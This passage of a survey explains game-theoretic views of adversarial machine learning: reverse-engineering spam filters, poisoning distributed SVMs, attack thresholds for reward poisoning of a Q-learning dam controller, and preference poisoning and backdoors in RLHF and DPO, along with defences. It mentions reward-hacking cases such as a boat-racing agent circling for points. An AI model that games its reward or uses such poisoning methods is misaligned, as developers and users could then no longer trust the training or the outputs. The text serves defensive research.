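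Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and instead study how he could reverse-engineer it. Keeping the classifier secret may not protect it for long if the attacker can test it. In the filter example, a spammer may know only that the pass mark is between 0 and 10. He can send himself a message that scores 5, see whether it arrives, and halve the range again with each further message. Seven messages narrow the range to less than a tenth of a point.

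### When the defender moves first

A learning program normally relies on new inputs coming from the same source as its training examples. Brückner and Scheffer, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that this fails when the sender of an email can take the filter into account. They make the learner the leader of a Stackelberg game and the sender the follower. The defender has to solve one optimization problem inside another. She works out how the sender would respond to each classifier, then chooses the classifier with the best result after that response. The table of pass marks does this for a single score and, unlike the third step in Dalvi and colleagues' game, allows the spammer to respond to the final filter.

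The Stackelberg model assumes that the sender knows the filter, which is usually pessimistic because email companies don't publish theirs. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) instead let both sides choose at the same time. They identify conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, use that equilibrium to build versions of two standard classifiers, and test them on email spam. Uniqueness matters because the players' interests are not exactly opposed. With several equilibria, the defender might prepare for one while the sender played another, and their choices might not be best responses to each other.

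Some filter games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In the example, if some spammers raise their messages to the pass mark, the defender can catch them by raising the mark slightly. If the mark is so high that the spammers give up, the defender does better by lowering it to 5, and they start again. At least one side would have to randomise to end the cycle.

### Poisoning a network of classifiers

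Suppose a program sets the defender's pass mark halfway between the average scores of the spam and the honest mail in its training data. If spam averages 2 and honest mail averages 8, the mark is 5. An attacker who alters a quarter of the honest examples so that they score 0 instead of 8 lowers the honest average to 6 and the mark to 4. A spammer who can add 3 points to a message's score can now get through a message that would otherwise score only 1. If the program used each group's median score instead of its average, and most honest examples scored close to 8, the same attack would hardly move the mark.

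Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines*, study poisoning when several computers learn together. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with a line, or the equivalent of a line in more dimensions, and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. It gives a point x the score w·x + b, where w holds the weights of the features, and classifies x by whether this score is positive or negative. Training minimizes

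½‖w‖² + C × Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

where y is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. The first term is smaller when the margin is wider, and the second penalizes points that are on the wrong side or too close to the line. The constant C sets the balance between them. In the distributed version, each computer, or node, keeps its own data and sends only its line to its neighbours, and all the nodes have to agree on one line in the end. Hospitals could train a classifier for a disease this way without sharing patient records.

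The attacker controls the training data at some of the nodes. He can move the points there but not change their labels, and each node has a limit on the sum of the squared distances he moves them. He tries to maximize the defender's training loss minus a penalty for each number he changes. Zhang and Zhu assume he knows her data, her method and the shape of the network, which they justify as the worst case.

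The game is not zero-sum, because only the attacker pays for his changes. But the defender's choice of line has no effect on that cost, so her best response stays the same if the model adds the cost to her payoff. The game then becomes zero-sum, and Zhang and Zhu compute its equilibrium by repeating these steps:

1. At each compromised node, find the attacker's best change to the data given the current line.
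2. At every node, find the best line given that change, the node's own data and its neighbours' latest lines.
3. Send the new lines to the neighbours and increase the penalty where they disagree.

They prove that the process converges whatever the shape of the network.

The equilibrium also favours smaller weights. If the attacker faces no penalty for changing the data, his best move at a node is to shift it as far as the limit allows in the direction of w. With a limit of 4, the shift has length 2. Up to a constant factor, this adds 2‖w‖ to the defender's loss, which is 10 for weights (3, 4) and 5 for weights half as large. The defender therefore accepts a few more training errors to get a wider margin.

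The table shows the percentage of test examples the classifier got wrong when the attacker controlled one of six nodes. The data were artificial points, emails, and handwritten 2s and 9s. In the star, one central node is linked to all the others. In the chain, no node has more than two links.

| Node under attack | Artificial points | Emails | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 16–17 | 14 |
| Centre of the star | 43 | 43 | 47 |
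| Outer node of the star | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Inner node of the chain | 36 | 42 | 43 |
| End of the chain | 28 | 37 | 33 |

A single compromised node did great damage, especially if it had many neighbours. But when the attacker controlled every node and had a fixed total limit, networks with more links per node made slightly fewer errors. Links spread false information from a compromised node, but they also let nodes learn from each other. Errors rose quickly after an attack began and slowly returned to normal after it stopped. Zhang and Zhu therefore call the method resilient, although the recovery depends on the attacker no longer altering the data.

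Doubling the training examples at the compromised node, from 50 to 100, reduced the error rate on the digits from 36 to 32 per cent. Without an attack, the error rate also fell, from 18.5 to 15.7 per cent, so more than half of the improvement would have occurred anyway.

These attackers were extremely strong. With every node compromised, the limit for the artificial data would have let the attacker move each of the 180 training points by more than 23 units, although the centres of the two groups were less than 3 units apart. A simple check for impossible values might have caught changes that large. The experiments also don't include a defender who ignores the attacker, so they measure the damage at equilibrium but not how much the defender gains by playing the game.

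*Game-Theoretic Design of Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines with Adversaries* (Zhang and Zhu, 2017) adds two defences that rely on such checks. With verification, a node accepts only reasonable information from its neighbours. With rejection, it also refuses unacceptable updates to its own line, which can protect the compromised nodes as well.

These attacks all target learning from labelled examples. An attacker can also poison the rewards of a program that learns by trial and error. Huang and Zhu (2019) say in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* that few earlier studies had examined this kind of attack.

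### Choosing a classifier at random

A defender with several classifiers can pick one at random for each input, much as she might change a network's configuration. Suppose she has two, and every altered input fools exactly one of them. If she always uses the same one, an attacker who knows which one can fool it every time. Choosing between them with equal probability cuts his success rate to half. But if he can find an input that fools both, randomising does not help.

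Real cases lie in between. If an attack designed for either of two classifiers fools that one 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, an even mix of the two lowers the attacker's success rate from 90 to 70 per cent. No mix can lower it below 50 per cent, because each attack fools even the less vulnerable classifier that often.

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this idea to neural networks that recognize images. It uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, like the one for web applications, but here the user may be legitimate or an attacker. A legitimate user wants a correct answer. An attacker knows how likely the defender is to use each network and chooses the attack that causes the most errors.

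In the first experiment, three networks of different designs read handwritten digits, and the attacker had one attack tailored to each. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each defence got wrong. (The last two rows are arithmetic from the paper's data, and differ slightly from its rounded results of 76 and 70 per cent.)

| Defence | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network | Worst case |
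|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88 | 52 | 25 | 88 |
| Perceptron | 64 | 98 | 62 | 98 |
| Recurrent network | 64 | 76 | 90 | 90 |
| Each a third of the time | 72 | 75 | 59 | 75 |
| 27, 6 and 67 per cent of the time | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The best mix makes all three attacks equally effective, as the best placement of the database did in the two-machine example. It still fails on most altered images because the attacks carry over from one network to another. The first attack fools every network at least 64 per cent of the time, so it will fool any mix of them at least that often. The defender needs each attack to work well on one network and badly on the others, a property Sengupta and colleagues call "differential immunity". They note that training the networks on separate parts of the data doesn't seem to provide it.

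For legitimate users, the mix is only slightly less accurate than the best single network, classifying 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly compared with 99.1 per cent. It is therefore worth using if more than about 2 per cent of images come from attackers.

The second experiment used six well-known networks for classifying photographs. The best mix classified 42 per cent of altered images correctly, compared with at most 22 per cent for any single network. But the paper's data imply that on ordinary photographs this mix would be right about 92 per cent of the time, and the best single network 95.5 per cent. That network would be the better choice unless attackers sent more than about 13 per cent of the images.

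Sengupta and colleagues also tested digit networks that they had trained on altered images with the right labels. According to the paper, the random defence was wrong about 24 per cent of the time and the best single network 20 per cent, although the defender could have used that network every time. The 24 per cent figure is probably for a defence that uses each network a third of the time, which would be wrong 23 per cent of the time on the paper's data. The best mix would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. But the strongest attack in this test used only 20 images, so the difference between 16 and 20 per cent is less than one image.

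These results hold only for the attacks in the game. Each attack targeted a single network, but an attacker who knows all the networks could look for changes that fool several at once. The attacker might also submit the same input repeatedly. If the defender draws a network at random again for each submission, an input that gets through half the time has an 87.5 per cent chance of getting through at least once in three attempts.

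### Honeypots inside a neural network

In 2020, Shan and colleagues proposed a defence that plants weaknesses, called trapdoors, in a neural network as honeypots. The defender trains the network so that secret patterns cause it to make particular mistakes. An attacker who searches for small changes that fool the network is likely to find a trapdoor, because trapdoors are easier to exploit than the network's natural weaknesses. An input that exploits a trapdoor produces recognizable activity inside the network, so the defender can raise an alarm.

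Nicholas Carlini then published a partial break of the defence. His altered inputs defeated the basic version by fooling the network without producing the activity that the detector checked for. Shan and colleagues amended the defence in response.

Like a honeypot in a computer network, a trapdoor works best on an attacker who doesn't expect it. An attacker who does expect it can look for changes to the input that fool the classifier and avoid the detector. This may be harder than fooling the classifier alone, and the defence is useful if it is much harder. Tests that use attacks designed for an undefended classifier can't measure how much harder it is.

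The filter that rejects messages scoring exactly 5 would look perfect in such a test, because it catches all 70 altered messages from the previous day and rejects no honest mail. Yet it would stop almost none of the messages that spammers alter the next day. A fair test would tell the attacker how the filter works, let him choose new changes, and then count the messages that get through. The table of pass marks gives this count for each mark, with 70 spam messages getting through at a mark of 5 and 30 at a mark of 6.

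## How can false rewards mislead a learning agent?

An attacker who can change the reward or cost signal on its way to a learning program can teach the program to act against its owner's interests. For example, a drone's reward may depend on how far GPS places it from its destination, so someone who forges the GPS signal also forges the reward. Huang and Zhu give this example in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*. They present false costs as a form of deception and cite work on honeypots, adversarial machine learning and moving-target defence as precedents. (This is Yunhan Huang. Zhu's co-author on the honeypot study was Linan Huang.)

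### A dam that learns from costs

Their main example is an agent that controls one valve of a hydroelectric dam. In each period, the agent can open the valve to generate electricity or shut it to save water. Each choice has a cost, and a negative cost is a gain. Shutting the valve at the highest water level has a cost of 30 because the reservoir may overflow.

| Water level | Cost if shut | Next level if shut | Cost if open | Next level if open |
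|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 30 | Highest | −5 | Highest 30%, middle 70% |
| Middle | 6 | Highest 60%, middle 40% | −10 | Highest 10%, middle 20%, lowest 70% |
| Lowest | 0 | Highest 10%, middle 50%, lowest 40% | 0 | Lowest |

The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run cost of each action at each level. After every period, it adds the cost it has just received to β times the lowest Q-value at the new level, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards the result. The discount factor β is 0.8 here, so a cost of 10 counts as 8 if it comes one period later. The estimates settle where

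Q(i, a) = c(i, a) + β Σ P(j | i, a) × min_b Q(j, b).

Here, c(i, a) is the cost of action a at level i, P is the probability of moving to level j, and the last term is the lowest Q-value at level j. With the true costs, the agent learns to open the valve at the two upper levels and shut it at the lowest.

| Water level | Q-value if shut | Q-value if open |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8.71 | −26.61 |
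| Middle | −15.47 | −27.19 |
| Lowest | −19.12 | −15.30 |

(The results of particular attacks on the dam are arithmetic from these data, unless a source is named.)

### What the attacker wants and knows

Huang and Zhu give the attacker one of two objectives. He may want to maximize the agent's true costs, or to make it learn a particular policy, such as keeping the valve shut at the highest level. Both objectives also include the cost of the attack, which may depend on how much or how often he changes the signal. Huang and Zhu distinguish four types of attacker by what each one knows.

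| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| Omniscient | The transition probabilities, the true cost of every action in every state, and everything that has happened so far |
| Peer | The states, actions and true costs so far |
| Ignorant | Only the true costs so far |
| Blind | Nothing |

An omniscient attacker isn't necessarily powerful, since he may be able to make only small changes or falsify costs only in certain states. An ignorant attacker can do great harm if he can reverse the sign of every cost. Shutting the valve at the highest level then appears to gain 30 in every period, and the agent learns to shut it at all three levels. A blind attacker who adds the same amount to every cost achieves nothing, because all the actions look worse by the same amount.

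Huang and Zhu call an attack "stealthy" if the agent receives the same false cost every time it takes the same action in the same state, however far that cost is from the true one. Reversing the sign of every cost is stealthy in this sense, and so is always reporting −1,000 instead of 30. They describe such attacks as hard to detect, although a simple check for impossible values would catch the second.

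### How far the estimates can move

Q-learning still converges if the attack is stealthy and the false costs are bounded. The agent gives new experience less and less weight as it learns, and its estimates settle at the values they would have reached if the false costs had been true. The agent's owner therefore can't conclude from convergence that the costs are true.

Huang and Zhu prove that no Q-value can change by more than the largest change in any cost, divided by 1 − β. In the dam example, where β is 0.8, that limit is five times the largest cost change. The factor is 1/(1 − β) because an error of 1 in every period adds up to 1 + β + β² + …, which equals 1/(1 − β). An attacker who adds 1 to every cost reaches the limit and raises all six Q-values by 5. If β were 0.99, they would rise by 100.

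Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar limit for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy instead of searching for the best one. The error the attack causes is at most a constant times the size of the attack.

The limit on Q-values protects the owner against small changes to the costs. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to shut the valve at the highest level and behave as before at the other two. The Q-values for shutting and opening it there are 8.71 and −26.61, so they differ by 35.32. To reverse their order, at least one has to move by half of that, or 17.66. A Q-value can move by at most five times the change in the costs, so the attacker has to change at least one cost by at least 17.66/5 = 3.532. If every false cost differs from the true one by less than that, the agent can never learn the attacker's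 policy. Huang and Zhu call this set of false costs the "robust region".

### What the attack takes

A change of 3.532 is necessary but may be far from sufficient. To find out what is sufficient, suppose that the agent follows the target policy for ever, and let V(i) be its long-run cost from level i under the false costs. The agent learns the target policy if and only if every other action a at every level i satisfies

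c̃(i, a) + β Σ P(j | i, a) × V(j) > V(i),

where c̃ is the false cost. In words, taking any other action once and then returning to the target policy must look worse than following the target policy throughout. Huang and Zhu prove this condition in matrix form, with V written as (I − βP)⁻¹c̃, where P and c̃ contain the transition probabilities and false costs of the target policy.

Now suppose the attacker changes only the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level.

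| False cost of shutting the valve | Q-value if shut | Q-value if open | What the agent learns to do at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the true cost) | 8.71 | −26.61 | Open |
| 0 | −21.29 | −26.61 | Open |
| −5.3 | −26.59 | −26.61 | Open |
| −5.4 | −27.00 | −26.77 | Shut |

The exact threshold is about −5.32, so the attacker has to lower this cost by 35.32, ten times the radius of the robust region. Until the agent's choice changes, the false cost affects only the Q-value of its own action, so it has to close the whole gap between the two actions. Once the valve stays shut, the reservoir stays full. The agent then estimates its long-run cost there at −27, but the true figure is 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150.

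The attacker can achieve the same result with smaller changes to all six costs. If he lowers the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level by slightly more than 17.66 and raises the other five by the same amount, the agent learns the target policy. Adding an equal amount to every cost doesn't affect the agent's choices, so this is equivalent to lowering that one cost by slightly more than 35.32. No attack that keeps every change below 17.66 can succeed. An owner who could limit each falsification to 10 would be safe from this attack, although she couldn't tell that from the robust region.

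The agent's decisions at the other levels are easier to change.

| Decision the attacker wants | Radius of the robust region | Change needed if he falsifies one cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve at the highest level | 3.53 | 35.3 |
| Shut it at the middle level | 1.17 | 11.7 |
| Open it at the lowest level | 0.38 | 3.8 |

An agent is most vulnerable when two actions have nearly the same long-run cost. Honest errors in the costs could also change such a decision, but the owner would then lose little. At the dam, the change in decision that would hurt the owner most is also the hardest to cause.

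### Changing behaviour from a distance

An attacker can change an agent's decision in one state by falsifying costs in another. Suppose he can change only the cost of opening the valve at the highest level, and raises it from −5 to 113. The agent then learns to keep the valve shut there, with a true long-run cost of 150. It also changes its behaviour at the lowest level, where the attacker has not altered any costs. Shutting the valve there would let the water rise towards the highest level, which is now so costly that the agent leaves the valve open and the reservoir stays empty.

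Huang and Zhu give a test for when an attacker who can falsify costs in only some states can induce a target policy, whatever the true costs are in the other states. In those other states, the attacker has to make the unwanted actions look worse by changing the apparent cost of the states that follow. The test uses a matrix H with one row for each unwanted action in a state where the attacker can't falsify costs and one column for each state where the attacker can. Its entries depend only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy. If some vector x makes every entry of Hx negative, the attacker can always succeed.

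At the dam, suppose the attacker can falsify costs at the two upper levels and wants the valve shut at the highest level and open at the other two. H then has a single row, (−0.59, −0.48), so Hx is negative for any positive x. The attacker therefore only has to make the upper levels look costly enough. Huang and Zhu note that falsifying costs at the highest level alone would also be enough. The test fails if, for example, the untouched states never lead to the falsified ones, because the false costs then don't affect decisions in the untouched states.

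### Attacks that pay for themselves

The two ways of keeping the valve shut at the highest level differ in how often the attacker has to falsify the cost. If he reports −5.4 instead of 30 for a shut valve, he has to do so in every period, because the valve stays shut. Reporting 113 instead of −5 for an open valve is a larger change, but once the agent has learned to shut the valve, he only has to make it when the agent occasionally tries opening it. The rest of the time, the agent receives the true cost of 30.

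In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study when attacks of the second kind are possible. They call a system attackable if an attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total falsification grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The agent can use any learning method whose average shortfall against the best policy shrinks to zero over time. To test whether a system is attackable, they use an optimization problem that maximizes the margin ε by which false rewards make each target action better than every alternative. The false rewards must leave the target actions' own rewards unchanged and stay within a size limit. They prove that the system is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive.

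In the dam example, if the agent rejected any cost outside the true range of −10 to 30, the second attack would fail, because nothing could look worse than a permanent cost of 30. The first attack would still work, but the attacker would have to sustain it indefinitely.

The limit may also come from how the agent generalizes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study systems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of features. Suppose a valve can be shut, half open or open, and the reward changes along a straight line as the valve opens. An attacker who wants the valve half open, but leaves the reward for that setting unchanged, can only tilt the line, so one of the two ends will look at least as good as the middle. In such a system, any successful attack must falsify feedback by a total amount that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even if the agent has no special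 defence. They also fitted linear models to more complex learning tasks and report that their test distinguished vulnerable tasks from robust ones. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original tasks, which are often not linear.

### An agent that doesn't answer back

The attacker of the dam faces a decision problem rather than a game, because the agent follows a fixed learning rule and treats every cost as true. He only has to find the smallest falsification that satisfies the inequalities. If he measures its size by the sum of the squared changes, standard software can find it. If he wants to falsify as few costs as possible, he has to search over combinations, which is harder. In either case he resembles a defender who plans for a naive intruder whose preferences she knows exactly. Huang and Zhu leave defences to later work. The problem becomes a game only if the agent or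 its owner considers that the costs may be false.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why learning from false rewards is difficult, though it deals mainly with errors rather than attacks. In one example, a boat-racing program scored well by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In another, an imaginary household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The paper's model adds to an MDP a function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent sees. Like a stealthy attack, this function always gives the same false reward in the same state.

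Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent can stay in room X, where it sees a reward of 0.2, or in room Y, where it sees 0.9. In one possible world, both readings are correct. In another, each true reward is 1 minus the reading.

| Policy | True reward if the readings are correct | True reward if they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stay in Y | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Choose by coin toss | 0.55 | 0.45 |

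The agent sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its two true rewards always add up to 1, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other. If it picks a single room, it may fall 0.7 short of the best possible reward. The coin toss reduces the largest possible shortfall to 0.35, and no policy can reduce it further. Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that, if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy.

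The same reasoning applies to the dam. If shutting the valve really had a cost of −5.4, the agent would receive exactly the same data as it does under the attack, so it cannot detect the attack from the costs, however long it keeps learning.

Knowing that few states are corrupt may not protect an agent from false rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct an easy environment with at most two corrupt states, where the agent can go anywhere and most states have a good reward. Even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward can settle in a corrupt state forever, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose up to 0.9 of a possible reward of 1 per step.

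### Evidence from elsewhere

The robot learns about the reward for showering only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states as well, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen. If at most q states give false readings, the agent can find a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q other states, because most of the readings will be correct. A single observation from a state known to be safe, such as the laboratory where the agent's makers test it, is also enough.

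An agent can receive careful human evaluations in a safe place, and it can find stories about what people value in many places. Watching a person act gives less reliable evidence about what people value, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states close to the current one, where the agent may misread those choices.

The majority vote protects against a faulty sensor but not against an attacker who controls the line carrying all the readings. At the dam, the additional evidence would have to arrive by another route, such as an engineer's inspection. In their 2020 chapter, Huang and Zhu therefore suggest encryption, backup channels, and learning methods that detect and discard corrupted feedback.

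An agent without other evidence can reduce its risk through quantilisation, which means picking at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of about 0.97, the agent chooses among roughly 32 states, so it has a 97 per cent chance of picking an uncorrupted one with a reward of at least 0.97. Everitt and colleagues prove that its average shortfall is at most about 0.06 per step. If one state in ten were corrupt, the bound would be 0.53.

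This protection requires many good states and few corrupt ones, but the dam has only three states. The agent must also be able to stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues describe a version for other environments but call it unsuitable for practical use, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

### Working backwards from the attack

An agent can infer more if it knows what an attacker is trying to do. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker wants a particular policy to beat every alternative by a certain margin and changes the rewards no more than necessary. Such an attack leaves a trace, because the alternatives that the attacker had to make worse now trail the target policy by exactly that margin.

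In an illustrative example, an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions, and an attacker wants it to choose A with a margin of 1. The smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squared changes, raises A's reward by 2.5 and lowers B's by the same amount.

| Action | True reward | Reward the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Without a defence, the agent chooses A and gets 2. With a defence, it notices that B's observed reward is exactly 1 below A's. It doesn't know how much the attacker changed the rewards, but it knows that he took from B whatever he added to A. The true rewards are therefore 4.5 − x for A and 3.5 + x for B, where x is at least 0. If the agent chooses A more often than B, a large x could make its average reward arbitrarily low. If it chooses them equally often, x cancels out and its average reward is 4. This is the best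 average it can guarantee, and it recovers half of the reward lost to the attack.

In larger problems, the agent finds its policy by solving a similar optimization over all the rewards that could have led to the ones it sees. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy's true score is never lower than its score under the false rewards, but that it can sometimes do worse than the attacker's policy. They can put an upper limit on the agent's loss compared with the best policy if its actions have little enough influence on which states come next. The limit depends partly on how much the attacker's policy would lose. In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence 0.03 and the best policy 0.34, so the defence recovered about 59 per cent of the loss.

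The impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues does not apply to this defence because the defence assumes a link between the false rewards and the true ones, but that assumption is also its weakness. The agent must set an upper limit on the margin it will treat as suspicious. If it sets the limit at 2 and the attacker uses a margin of 3, the agent sees rewards of 5.5 and 2.5, takes the large gap as a sign that they are true and chooses A. The attacker has to change each reward by 3.5 instead of 2.5 to achieve this. If the agent sets no limit, it will always distrust the runner-up, which reduces its reward from 4.5 to 4 when the rewards of 4.5, 3.5 and 0 are true.

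Each side's best choice thus depends on the other's, which makes the problem a game. Banihashem and colleagues leave analysing this game to future work. In their experiments, the defence clearly improved the agent's score as long as the defence's limit was at least as high as the attacker's margin. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because noise hides which actions trail by exactly the margin.

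### Poisoned human preferences

Companies train language models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new answers. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

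An attacker can poison either method by reversing some of the recorded choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that this attacker has less freedom than one who falsifies numerical rewards, because he can only reverse comparisons in a fixed collection. However, he may need to alter only a small share of the data. According to *SAFER* (2025), one earlier study implanted a hidden behaviour, or "backdoor", in models trained with DPO by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, and another manipulated models by reversing 0.3 per cent of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a backdoor that made a model give unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word.

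The same paper reports that tests on the PoisonBench benchmark showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned data and its effect. If the term has its usual meaning, each doubling of the share adds about the same amount to the effect, so the first few poisoned examples do the most harm per example. A defender therefore has little reason to expect a small share to have no effect.

Most defences try to find the false labels. *SAFER* mentions several that filter the data with rules of thumb or by comparing the judgements of several models. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) instead limit the harm a false label can do. They assume a simple model in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each answer is. Reversing a comparison then changes its effect on the model during training by a fixed amount, which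 depends on how much the features of the two answers differ. The defender can calculate this amount for every pair in advance, without knowing which labels are false.

Their first method removes the K pairs that could do the most harm, where K is an upper limit on the number of false labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 pairs could each shift the training by 2 units and the other 95 by 0.5 each, and that the attacker can reverse five labels. Without the defence, he can shift the average by up to 5 × 2/100 = 0.1. If the defender removes the five most dangerous pairs, the attacker can shift it by at most 5 × 0.5/95 ≈ 0.026, even if he knows about the defence. But the model also loses what it would have learned from those pairs. A softer version keeps them and gives them less weight.

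Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 160,000 comparisons from a public collection, with 30 per cent of the labels reversed. They call this a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each trained model diverged from one trained with standard DPO on honest data, so lower figures are better.

| Attack | Training method | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| On the pairs with the most impact | Standard DPO | 0.155 |
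| | Softer version | 0.064 |
| | Removal | 0.018 |
| Aimed at a particular policy | DPO with a penalty for large changes | 0.130 |
| | Softer version with the penalty | 0.123 |
| | Removal with the penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack suits the defence unusually well because the attacker reversed the pairs with the most impact and the defender removed an equal number of such pairs. Hardly any false labels can have remained, so the remaining divergence of 0.018 probably reflects the lost data. Against the attack aimed at a particular policy, removal reduced the divergence by only 9 per cent. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The tests also used a simple model built on a small text encoder, not a full language model, and the proofs don't extend beyond such simple models.

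The defender faces the same difficulty in choosing K as in choosing the margin in Banihashem and colleagues' defence. If she sets K too low, she loses the guarantee, and if she sets it too high, she discards honest data.

Developers can also avoid using human comparisons. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model produces several answers to each prompt and a fixed rule scores them. The paper considers this method essentially immune to poisoned preferences because no outside labels enter the training. It notes an exception for decentralised training, in which computers that the developer doesn't control produce some of the answers. A fixed rule can still reward the wrong thing, as the score in the boat race did, so the developer needs a way to judge the results that doesn't depend on the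 rule.

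## Can a defender use false rewards to mislead an attacker?

The attacker of the dam changed an agent's behaviour by falsifying its costs. A defender can try something similar by setting up decoys, which add false rewards to what an intruder expects to gain from breaking into machines. But the agent at the dam learned from costs it received in every period, whereas the intruder plans his attack in advance and gains nothing until he reaches a target.

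### Bait for a planner

Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense with Deception in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, model the attack as a Markov decision process, as Durkota and colleagues did for honeypot placement. The attacker earns a reward if he reaches a target, and the defender knows what he wants. She has a fixed list of places for decoys and a limited amount of false reward to divide among them. The attacker can't tell decoys from real targets, and the attack ends when he reaches either.

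Her problem has two levels, because she chooses the apparent rewards and he then chooses his plan:

maximise D(π*) over y, where π* maximises A(π, y) and Σ y(s) ≤ h.

Here y(s) is the apparent reward at decoy s, h is the budget and π is an attack plan. A(π, y) is what the attacker expects to earn from the plan, and D(π*) is the chance that the attacker's best plan ends at a decoy.

Suppose an intruder can try to reach one of three machines. He has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a real server worth 10, a 50 per cent chance of reaching decoy X and a 30 per cent chance of reaching decoy Y. If he fails, the network shuts him out. (Numbers in this section's examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) He expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 from the server. To lure him away from it, the defender must make X look worth more than 6/0.5 = 12, or Y more than 6/0.3 = 20. The defender has a budget of 15.

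| Apparent reward of X | Apparent reward of Y | He expects from X | He expects from Y | He tries for | Chance that he ends at a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 | The server | 0% |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 | The server | 0% |
| 12.1 | 0 | 6.05 | 0 | X | 50% |
| 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | X | 50% |

Dividing the budget equally between the two decoys achieves nothing, because neither then looks better than the server. Once X looks worth slightly more than 12, spending the rest of the budget makes no difference.

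### Solving both levels at once

In a larger network, the defender can't try every division of the budget and work out the attacker's best plan each time. Ma and colleagues instead replace the attacker's problem with conditions that hold only if his plan is the best one. Each action in each state has a shortfall, which is how much worse it is for him than the best action there. The conditions require that

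shortfall × how often he takes the action = 0,

so he never takes an inferior action. When X looks worth 15, the server has a shortfall of 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 and Y has one of 7.5, so he tries only for X. With these conditions, the two levels become a single optimisation that standard software can solve. On a grid of 100 cells, this took less than a second.

Ma and colleagues also consider an attacker who makes mistakes. He chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(v/τ), where v is the reward he expects from it and τ measures how erratic he is, a model economists call quantal response. Suppose τ is 1 in the example. If X looks worth 12.1, he expects almost the same from X and the server, so he picks X only 51 per cent of the time and ends at the decoy 26 per cent of the time. If the defender spends all 15 on X, he picks X 82 per cent of the time and ends at the decoy 41 per cent of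 the time. The extra spending, which made no difference against a perfect planner, now helps the defender.

The shortfall conditions don't fit this attacker, since he sometimes takes inferior actions. The defender's program therefore improves her plan in small steps. It first chooses a target behaviour for the attacker, shifted slightly towards the decoys. It then searches for apparent rewards, within the budget, that would bring an erratic attacker's behaviour as close as possible to that target. This search is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. The method took 35 minutes on the same grid, and it may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

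Both methods assume fixed decoy locations. Choosing the locations as well is NP-hard. *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) treats decoy allocation as a hypergame and gives the defender a qualitative objective instead of a reward to maximise.

### Planning for mistakes

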